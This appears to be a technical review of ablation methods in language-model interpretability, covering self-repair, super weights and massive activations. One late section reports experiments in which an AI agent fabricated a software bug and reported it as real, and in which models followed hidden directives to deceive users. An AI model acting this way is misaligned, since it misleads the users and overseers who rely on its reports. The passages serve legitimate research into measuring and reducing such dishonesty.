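Testing on new tasks is therefore essential. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers and selected the top 0.1%. They then ablated those neurons while the model did each of the other tasks.

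| Neurons selected for a task in | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning. Differences in task difficulty are unlikely to explain the results, because the intact models scored about equally well in all four domains and the losses depended on which neurons the researchers removed. This is much stronger evidence of specialisation than either aphasia study provides.

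Two features of the method still make a selective deficit more likely to appear. One is that tasks in the same domain can be very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these", and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain why tasks in a domain share neurons. The link between domain and shared neurons remained, but controlling for the prompts' overall meaning left it only about a third as strong as controlling for simpler measures of similarity did. They checked only the overlap between sets of neurons, not the losses after ablation.

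The other feature is the replacement value. Han and colleagues gave the selected neurons the values they would have had on the other version of the item, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. This is closer to a swap than to an ablation. The method is also likely to miss neurons that the model needs for every task, because it barely changes a neuron that behaves the same way in both versions.

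The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B using ordinary mean ablation, which does disturb such neurons. Ablating the language neurons now lowered performance on other language tasks by 6.2 points instead of 19.6, and ablating the physical neurons lowered performance on other physical tasks by 1.8 points instead of 14.9. Performance in other domains fell by about 0.6 points in both cases. The specialisation remained, but became slight for physical reasoning.

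Selecting more neurons also weakened the pattern. In the same model, with the original replacement method, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons did 12.9 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. For the top 5%, the ratio was 2.6. The models evidently contain some highly specialised neurons, along with many that different domains share.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation closer to the one of interest here. They sorted the components of Qwen2.5-7B by whether they responded more to questions about facts or to linguistic puzzles that require reasoning. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the reasoning components lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. But they used only 30 questions of each kind, so each main effect amounts to four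 or five questions. The paper also describes no separate set of questions for testing the ablations, so the result could have the same problem that invalidated the Cinderella lesions.

The J-space study does better here because its researchers derived the J-lens from general text and did not select directions for their importance to multi-step reasoning. This kind of selection therefore cannot explain why reasoning suffered most.

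### Deficits that occur together

Researchers sometimes make the opposite inference. If two abilities fail together, they conclude that the two share a mechanism. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used this inference in *On Emergent Social World Models* to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. They asked whether language models use the same units for this as for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony.

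The researchers chose units by a method from brain imaging. In one comparison, they gave each model stories about a person with a false belief and control stories about, for example, an outdated photograph, and looked for units whose activity differed between the two. They then zeroed the selected units, up to 1% of the model's total. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units that showed the least difference. They repeated this in 20 models with eight ways of selecting the units.

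Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than the control ablation did. On the scale of the statistical model, theory of mind scores fell by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than in the control, and pragmatics scores fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from removing that many units, regardless of which ones.

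The evidence that the deficit was selective is weaker still. When Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the losses directly, they could not establish that pragmatics scores had fallen more than general language scores. General language scores did not clearly fall, but a clear loss on one task and an unclear loss on another do not establish that the losses differ. The ablations also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow which objects are where as a text describes changes. The selected units might serve this more basic skill, which stories about people's beliefs often require.

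Even a clear pair of deficits would not show that the same units serve both abilities. A brain injury can damage two unrelated systems that happen to be neighbours. Plaut and Shallice mention this as a possible reason why the symptoms of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, usually appear together. Similarly, the 1% of a language model's units selected for ablation could include some that serve theory of mind and others that serve pragmatics. Researchers could test this by splitting the selected units into smaller groups and ablating each group separately. If the two abilities share units, ablating a group should not impair one ability and spare the other, however the units are split.

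Which symptoms occur together also depends on the system. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* found that, in texts clinicians had checked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people with aphasia, but only three pairs did in the damaged models. The cause of those pairings in people therefore can't be something that every system producing language must have.

Overlap between the selected units is more direct evidence of sharing. In the Cinderella and sandwich experiments, the lesions imitating Broca's aphasia and those imitating Wernicke's aphasia in the same model shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set. In total, they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more like one type of aphasia, it usually made the answer more like the other too. Removing the two sets of heads produced different-looking answers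 even though much of the damage was the same.

### The reverse of the J-space pattern

None of these studies found the full reverse of the J-space result, which would be a model that can still reason silently but can no longer write fluently. Han and colleagues came closest. Their reasoning tasks are partly comparable with those in the J-space battery, since they include sums such as 149 + 577 + 205 and short programs in which one calculation feeds into the next. The models had to answer these without writing out the steps. Ablating the language neurons lowered scores on tasks outside the language domain by less than half a point on average, so reasoning of this kind appears to have survived.

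The language tasks are less comparable. In most of them, the model has to choose the form of a word that fits, such as "is" or "are" after "the keys". The nearest task in the J-space battery is judging whether sentences are acceptable, which the ablation spared. A model that sometimes chooses the wrong verb form has a deficit in grammar, but it may still be able to write a fluent page.

Han and colleagues give a single example from free writing. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model gave correct physics in faulty grammar when its language neurons were ablated, and wrong physics in good grammar when its physical-reasoning neurons were ablated. But the researchers had to zero the top 5% of neurons to make these opposite errors visible, and their larger experiment had found much less selectivity at that level.

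Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, argue that reasoning depends mainly on the matrix that writes the output of the attention heads into the residual stream, while other parts of the model contribute more to fluent dialogue. If so, damaging those other parts should impair fluency more than reasoning. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* covers lesions to both the matrix and the other parts, but its prompts test only writing, comprehension and repetition, so the results can't show whether reasoning survived.

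Researchers could try to assemble a double dissociation from existing studies. Without its most active J-space directions, Claude can judge grammar but struggles with silent arithmetic, while the models in Han and colleagues' study make grammatical errors without their language neurons but can still do arithmetic. This comparison assumes that the different models were organised the same way before the damage, as neuropsychologists assume of their patients. It also combines two different kinds of intervention. Researchers could avoid both problems by running the J-space ablation and a mean ablation of the language neurons on the same open-weight model, with the same tests of silent reasoning and free writing. If each ablation impaired a different task more, difficulty alone could not explain the results. The model might still use its J-space for fluent writing, though, just as Plaut and Shallice's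 network used its clean-up units for abstract words.

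## When ablation has no effect

A selective deficit includes a null result, because the ablation has no measurable effect on some tasks. For example, Claude can still classify sentiment without its most active J-space directions. This doesn't show that the J-space normally plays no part in that task, because a model can use a component for a task and still manage without it. Null results are hard to interpret even in a network small enough to inspect completely.

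Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a network with only 635 parameters to predict how people respond to 64 syllogisms, the two-premise arguments of classical logic. One of its pathways combines five internal states, and a learned gate gives each state a weight. On 13 syllogisms left out of the training data, this pathway's predictions correlated at 0.8475 with people's responses. Removing state 4 cut the correlation to 0.2642, but removing state 3 barely changed it, to 0.8474.

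State 3 is clearly dispensable for these 13 syllogisms. The network might not use it, or the other states might produce the same predictions without it. Anthony's procedure makes the second possibility harder to detect, because it rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, which gives state 3's share to the other states. State 3 never had the largest gate weight on any of the 64 syllogisms, which suggests that the network doesn't use it but doesn't establish this. State 5 never had the largest weight on the 13 test syllogisms either, and removing it cut the correlation to 0.5519.

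### Five readings and how to tell them apart

A null result has at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up experiment.

| Reading | Why nothing changed | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenon | The component has no effect on any behaviour | Removing or altering it changes nothing on any task, even when other components are missing too |
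| Redundancy | Another component already does the same job | Removing both destroys performance, but removing one leaves the other's output unchanged |
| Self-repair | Other components change and make up for the loss | A deficit appears when the experimenter holds those components at their normal outputs |
| Incomplete removal | Enough of the component's contribution survived | A more thorough ablation causes a deficit, while an equally large disturbance elsewhere does not |
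| Unsuitable test | This task does not need the component, but another does | The same ablation impairs the other task |

A single positive result can establish any of the other four readings, but not the epiphenomenon reading. It becomes more plausible as the others fail, but an untested task or an undiscovered backup could always overturn it.

To test for self-repair, the experimenter freezes components, holding them at their normal outputs so that they can't respond to the ablation. But if the ablated component passes an intermediate result to later components, as the J-space seems to, freezing all the later ones would hide the loss completely, because their normal outputs already reflect that result. The experimenter should therefore freeze only the components suspected of compensating.

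### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose a model needs a piece of information that component A and component B can each supply. Guessing earns nothing on the task.

| Components left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100% |
| A only | 100% |
| B only | 100% |
| Neither | 0% |

Removing component A or component B alone doesn't lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 100 points. Someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

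*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) uses an example like this to explain why an account of how a model works can be accurate but incomplete. An account that includes only A correctly describes one way the model gets the answer, but wrongly predicts that the model will fail without A. The paper therefore proposes removing the same parts from the account and the full model, and checking whether the two still perform alike.

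Researchers found that ablation had little effect when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, where the right ending is "Mary". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all three reduced the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers". Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

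Finding backups by testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed, and look for heads whose ablation does more damage the second time. They also prove that ablating heads only in the intact model isn't enough, because a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component there.

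In a test, the method ranked a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the method started instead from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

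On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29 (about 11%). Removing the name movers and the backups together reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the two separate reductions. Redundancy would produce this excess, but the backups were not simple duplicates. Their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were missing. Freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, whereas exact duplicates could have done the task without changing. GPT-2 small therefore relies at least partly on self-repair.

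### How self-repair shrinks the measured effect

Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the right answer's score. When an experimenter removes it, other components add 1.5 more than usual, so the score falls by only 0.5. The measured effect understates the component's normal contribution by a factor of 4. If other components restore a share p of the loss, the factor is 1 / (1 − p), which is 2 when they restore half and 10 when they restore 90%.

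Measuring only accuracy can miss even the loss that remains after repair. If the right answer normally leads by 1.2 and the ablation reduces its lead to 0.7, the model still answers correctly. Without the repair, the right answer would have trailed by 0.8. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report no effect, even though the component normally contributes 2.0, more than the entire lead.

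In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation on this scale in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more than usual, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. By the formula above, the measured effects were less than a third of the layers' direct contributions.

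The Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't come to rely on any one of them. This result also ruled out Wang and colleagues' earlier suggestion that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating individual attention heads in several families of models. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. No single correction factor can therefore convert the measured effect of an ablation into a component's normal contribution.

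Some of this repair comes from rescaling the model's final vector, which requires no change in any other component. Before a model scores its possible next words, it divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the right word's score is 10, and a head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head shortens the vector by 2% and the other components stay the same, the new score is 9.5 / 0.98, or about 9.7. The score falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

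### Do other components really step in?

The worked example assumed that other components added 1.5 after the ablation. The same measurements could also arise if a component adds 2.0 to the right answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 1.5. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score again falls by 0.5. In this case, though, the measured effect is accurate, because the component's net contribution before the ablation was only 0.5.

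The fourfold correction is therefore right when a backup component compensates and wrong when the ablation only stops another component from subtracting. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by dividing the repair into its sources. It uses sentences like the one about Mary and John, and measures separately a group of heads that normally lower the score of whichever name the model is about to produce. After the ten most important name-retrieving heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by the score-lowering heads, 0.51 from all the other heads and MLP blocks, and 0.14 from rescaling. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include the effect of other components that stopped subtracting.

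Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the measured effect on the verdict. They gradually shifted each neuron's activity from its value for a true statement towards its value for a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neuron. They then measured how 81 later directions responded.

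The contributions of 68 of the 81 directions changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those increased as the signal weakened. If the directions compensated only once something had broken, their contributions should have stayed flat and then risen. This suggests that the parts that seem to repair the ablated model are responding to a weaker signal exactly as they always do. On this view, ablation hasn't reorganised the model, and the assumption that the ablated model is the intact model minus a part still holds.

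This could also explain why self-repair is so noisy. Zero, mean and resample ablation each shift a neuron's activity by an amount that varies between prompts, so a response proportional to that shift would vary too. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false verdicts, and they chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The proportion that opposed the signal may be quite different for other tasks and directions.

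Their account is compatible with the results from GPT-2 small, where the backup heads contributed more as more name movers were removed. But those heads already supported the right name in the intact model, and they supported it about three times as strongly after the ablation. Because they added support and didn't just stop subtracting it, the small drop in the margin does understate how much of the answer the name movers normally supply.

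How much a model repairs can also depend on its size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, after damage that directly removed 0.5 from the margin. The model with 410 million parameters finished 0.05 above its normal margin, while the model with 12 billion parameters finished 0.38 below its own. The same direct damage would look like a null result in the smaller model and a clear deficit in the larger one. The researchers found a similar trend in another family of models, but they studied only one kind of task, so the results can't show how much a model like Claude would compensate for a missing J-space.

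Most of this research concerns components that directly promote an answer. The J-space is supposed to carry intermediate results, such as *spider*, which later components turn into an answer. A model might be better or worse at replacing a lost intermediate result than at replacing a lost direct contribution to the right answer.

### Information that nothing reads

A null result is especially puzzling when the ablated component contains information relevant to the task. Researchers often find such information by training a probe to recover some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered, but the model may not use it.

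A later component responds only to the directions that its weights pick out. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, a probe can find a direction that separates Spanish from French even if no later component responds to it. The activations at a word usually identify the word itself, so training a probe to tell animal names from other nouns could also create a distinction that the model never uses.

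*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests how much of the information found by a probe affects the answer. For 90 two-hop questions, the researchers derived a direction for the unstated intermediate from many prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this direction into a J-space part, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept on 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on only 28%.

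That 28% also depended mostly on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space content at its normal values, swapping the rest changed the answer on only 6% of trials. So swapping most of the information that identified the concept had little effect on the answer unless the swap also changed the J-space.

This experiment is also relevant to incomplete removal. If information outside the J-space can alter what appears inside it, later layers may be able to rebuild a concept that an ablation has removed. A null result from ablating a single layer would then show only that the remaining layers were enough to restore the concept. Similarly, the wider J-space ablation could have no effect on a task because it left enough information to perform it.

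In a separate training run of Anthony's small network, one of the five states, taken by itself, strongly favoured conclusions of the form "some A are not C". Yet the gate never gave that state the largest weight on any syllogism. Someone who looked only at its output might call it a specialist in such conclusions, though the network may hardly have used it. Ahmad and colleagues found the same mismatch in much larger models, where some directions that clearly promoted or suppressed words such as "true" had no effect on the verdict in the intact model, and others worked against it.

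### A null result holds for one task and one model

In the J-space study, the same ablation had no effect on a model before some extra training and a clear effect afterwards. The study trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. It then tested whether this training made the model more honest when nobody asked it to reflect.

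One test used 27 records of an AI agent that had looked for software bugs, found none, and created one by editing the code. Haiku continued each record by writing a short progress report. A language model graded each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for explicitly presenting the bug as real. The average dishonesty score was 0.25 before the reflection training and 0.07 after it.

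The researchers then ablated the J-lens vectors for 176 tokens related to ethics and reflection, in both versions of the model.

| Version of Haiku 4.5 | Dishonesty before ablation | Dishonesty after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Removing these directions from the trained model reversed about 83% of the improvement, since (0.22 − 0.07) / (0.25 − 0.07) = 0.83. Someone who had tested only the original model might have concluded that the directions have nothing to do with honesty. The null result in the original model is also a control, because it shows that the ablation does not make every version of Haiku less honest.

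That null result probably means the original model was not using these directions on this test. The researchers chose the tokens partly because they became more active after the training, which helps explain why removing them mattered more in the trained model. The original model might still use the same directions in other situations.

A second test gives some reason to think so. It used 100 role-play scenarios in which the model's instructions contained a hidden directive to deceive the user, such as by exaggerating legal risks to win more business. The J-space researchers chose 63 ethics-related tokens in the same way as before. Ablating their vectors raised the original model's deception score from 0.38 to 0.48, and the trained model's from 0.05 to 0.23. Ablating related vectors had made no difference to the original model's bug reports, but these vectors did seem to restrain its deception.

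The second test is weaker evidence about the training, however. Ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10. Only the remaining 0.08 is specific to the trained model, so some of the apparent reversal may have come from removing restraints that Haiku had before the training.

### What a selective deficit says about epiphenomenalism

If the J-space is an epiphenomenon, it affects none of the model's behaviour, so a single genuine effect is enough to refute that claim. If ablating the J-space destroys Claude's ability to answer two-hop questions because the model has lost what the J-space contributed, then the J-space helps produce those answers and doesn't merely reflect computation done elsewhere.

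An ablation can also cause a deficit by upsetting later layers. The swaps help rule this out, since they led Claude to specific wrong answers that general damage would be unlikely to produce. The case against epiphenomenalism is strongest for tasks where researchers have evidence from both swaps and ablations. For sonnets and summaries, it depends more on the ablation.

When ablating the J-space doesn't impair a task, its role in that task remains uncertain. The J-space may have no influence on how Claude classifies sentiment, even while it carries relevant words, just as the label *Spanish* can be present without affecting how Claude continues a Spanish passage. Or the J-space may normally contribute, and the task survives because a duplicate exists elsewhere or other components compensate. Ablating the J-space in more layers makes incomplete removal less likely but can't distinguish between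 these possibilities. To do that, researchers would have to find the components that might take over, then freeze them or remove them along with the J-space.

The same caution applies to individual words in the J-space. In one experiment, researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option it had previously rejected. The word *BUT* then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option it had been given. The researchers interpret the word as an unspoken objection. The two-hop results show that J-space content can affect behaviour, but not that this *BUT* does. Removing it and checking whether Claude's argument changes would be a first test, though if nothing changed, all five readings would again be possible.

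## When ablation makes everything fail

If an ablation makes a model fail at everything, including writing fluent text, the component clearly mattered to the model, but its function is almost as uncertain as after a null result. Similarly, in a computer, removing the circuit that adds numbers stops every program because every program uses addition. Removing the power supply also stops every program, although it delivers the same voltage whatever program is running. Even a wire that no program needs can stop every program if someone connects it to the wrong voltage and the fault spreads.

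When a language model fails at everything after an ablation, the same three explanations are possible. The component may do work that every task requires, or it may be infrastructure that carries no information about the task. Or the ablation may have pushed the model's activations into a state that never occurs in normal use, so later layers produce nonsense regardless of what the component did.

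### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested ablation on a device that engineers already understood. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes their simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

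Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The remaining 385 mattered for one or two of the games. Some of them mattered only for Donkey Kong, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that they were Donkey Kong transistors.

Jonas and Kording reject that conclusion because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none of them is specific to a game. A transistor can matter for only one of three games because the other two don't happen to depend on it when they start, and a fourth game might depend on it. When removing a transistor stops every game, that doesn't identify its function either, since a transistor that helps keep the chip's clock running and one that helps decode instructions could both have this effect.

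Nobody designed a transistor just for Donkey Kong, but training could produce a language model component that serves only one kind of task. So although the experiment shows that neither a collapse nor a selective deficit is enough to identify a component's function, it doesn't show that selective deficits in language models are always misleading.

### One weight among billions

Removing certain very small parts of a language model can make it collapse. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set to zero just one of the roughly seven billion weights, or learned numbers, in Llama-7B. The model then wrote gibberish, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always spread its guesses evenly over 100 tokens would have a perplexity of 100.) Average accuracy on seven tests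 fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

Yu and colleagues say that removing this "super weight" reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, which slightly exaggerates the loss. Guessing would earn about 28.6% on average, so the retained score, R, is 0.16. R is 0.35 on PIQA, which offers two answers to questions about everyday physical tasks, and 0.01 on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

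*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the experiment on five models with known super weights. The last column shows its results on ARC-Easy, a four-option test of school science, converted to retained scores.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | R on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 0.06 |
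| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 0.00 |

Perplexity rose enormously in all five, but OLMo-7B kept almost three-quarters of its above-chance score in school science. A researcher could describe this as a selective deficit in which the model lost the ability to write but kept its knowledge, roughly the reverse of the J-space result. Subramanian and colleagues instead attribute the score to the test format, because the model only has to rank four given answers and can still do so after damage that ruins free text. The ablation may also have been incomplete, because Yu and colleagues list four super weights for OLMo-7B and the replication removed two.

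Subramanian and colleagues also tested five other models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose the weights to test in those models by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for sudden spikes in the activations. Yu and colleagues had already found that most large weights are dispensable, so the null results don't show that these five models lack super weights.

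### Massive activations

The super weight in Llama-7B is in an early MLP block, where it helps produce a very large activation in the residual stream. Removing the weight made that activation 75% smaller. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found such activations in many models (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). In LLaMA2-7B, the median activation magnitude is about 0.2, but the two largest activations average about 2,557 and −1,507 and vary little between texts.

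When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the model's four massive activations to zero in one layer, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same four activations to their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these activations, but it can do the tests without whatever information about the text their small variations might carry.

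Rescaling may explain why removing the massive activations is so disruptive. Each block in these models rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before reading it. Suppose that the two largest activations occur at one token position, and that the other 4,094 numbers there have a typical size of 0.5. Those other numbers form a vector of length 0.5 × √4,094, or about 32, while the two massive activations form one of length √(2,557² + 1,507²), or about 2,968. Rescaling therefore normally shrinks everything else almost to nothing, and later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the token is. Removing the two activations makes every other number at that position about 93 times larger after rescaling, so later layers receive a vector unlike any they normally process.

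Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, confirm that massive activations make these vectors nearly constant, and argue that the model uses them like extra parameters. One use is to form an attention sink, a token to which many attention heads give most of their attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that no sink formed in LLaMA3-8B after researchers removed the first MLP block's contribution to the opening token.

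*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) suggests that the sink damps the temporary amplification of differences between token positions that repeated attention can cause. When Li removed the sink from Llama-3-8B by holding three massive dimensions at fixed values, a measure of how large this amplification can get rose from 1.4 to 7.4. Li also found that models with a different kind of rescaling damp this amplification elsewhere, so the same ablation need not have the same effect in every model.

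It is still unclear whether language models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changes to a model's design could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports a different architectural test, whose results favour the view that massive activations have a real function. If Sun, Canziani and colleagues are right, the collapse shows only that a model trained with massive activations has come to rely on them, much as Tian's genome networks relied on blocks that other networks could do without.

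### The value put in the component's place

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compares zero and mean ablation of massive activations in a wide range of models. The table gives the perplexity of five of these models on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
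| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In Mistral-7B, zero ablation causes total collapse, while mean ablation gives a null result. Both results are valid because the methods test different things. Zero ablation tests whether the model relies on the activation being large, while mean ablation tests whether it relies on how the activation varies across inputs. In Phi-4, even zero ablation did little harm. Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models collapse.

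Most components are less extreme, but the replacement value matters for them too. Li and Janson separate the damage from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information the component would have supplied about the current input. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or give them a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

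Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. Let g(a) be the model's average loss when the component's output is always a. Optimal ablation sets the output to a*, the value that makes g(a) smallest. Zero ablation has loss g(0), and mean ablation has loss g(mean). Resample ablation draws a at random, so its loss is an average of g(a) over many values. None of these losses can be lower than g(a*), and any excess is due to spoofing.

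Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the puzzle about which of two people received an apple. The table gives the inverse of their ratios, which shows how much damage each method did to the median component relative to optimal ablation.

| Replacement | Damage (optimal ablation = 1) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 |
| Output on another random prompt | 5.6 |
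| Average output | 3.0 |
| Optimal constant | 1.0 |

For the median component, roughly eight-ninths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The methods also ranked the components' importance differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. These figures come from one small model and one task, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in other models or tasks.

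The mildest replacement is sometimes less informative than a harsher one. An optimal constant can preserve whatever a component contributes on every input, so a component the model needs may look unimportant. It helps to run both a zero ablation and one that preserves the constant part, as massive activations show. If performance collapses under the first but doesn't change under the second, that suggests the model relies on a steady background value.

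The choice of replacement value matters less in some experiments. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports that lesions to whole weight matrices produced broadly similar symptoms when the damaged weights were set to their mean instead of zero, probably because those weights usually average close to zero anyway.

### Disturbances of the same size

As a control for the collapse, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of ordinary activations, each close to the median size, and performance did not fall. But zeroing an activation of about 0.2 hardly moves the residual stream, while zeroing the two largest massive activations in the earlier example moves it by nearly 3,000. The control shows that zeroing four activations isn't enough by itself to ruin the model, but not whether moving the residual stream as far in some other direction would also ruin it.

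A matched-size control tests whether the size of the disturbance alone explains the collapse. If the ablation changes the activation from h to h − d, the experimenter chooses a unit vector u in an unrelated direction and changes the activation to h + ‖d‖u, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The two disturbances are then equally large at that token position and layer. If only the ablation causes a collapse, size alone cannot explain it.

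A change in a random direction may still be too weak a comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a random change may fall along directions that later layers hardly use. A change of the same size along a direction the model does use could be much more harmful, even if it had nothing to do with the ablated component's function.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes controls for this problem in its test of how ablating the J-space affects Claude's experiential language. Some controls took directions from the model's activations on unrelated text, and others used features found by a sparse autoencoder. At each position, the researchers weakened the activation along the one or ten directions that matched it best, and scaled the change to the size that the J-space ablation would have produced there. In one version, they first removed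 the J-space part of each control direction. These controls test whether the effect comes from disturbing any direction that the model uses strongly.

A control disturbance of matched size can also make the model fail as badly as the ablation does. That would suggest the layer can't tolerate a disturbance that large, so the collapse would reveal little about the component. The experimenter would have to reduce both disturbances until their effects differed, or replace the component's output with something closer to its normal value.

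### How the outcome depends on dose

Ablating the same component can produce a null result, a selective deficit or a collapse, depending on how much of it the experimenter removes. The useful range can be narrow. In the experiments on experiential language, removing more than ten J-lens directions, or ablating later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent.

Haiku 4.5 had no such range, because it became incoherent first. This result doesn't show whether Haiku uses its J-space to describe experience. Researchers can observe a selective loss of experiential language only if it occurs at a lower dose than incoherence. If the loss would require a higher dose, the model becomes incoherent before they can observe it.

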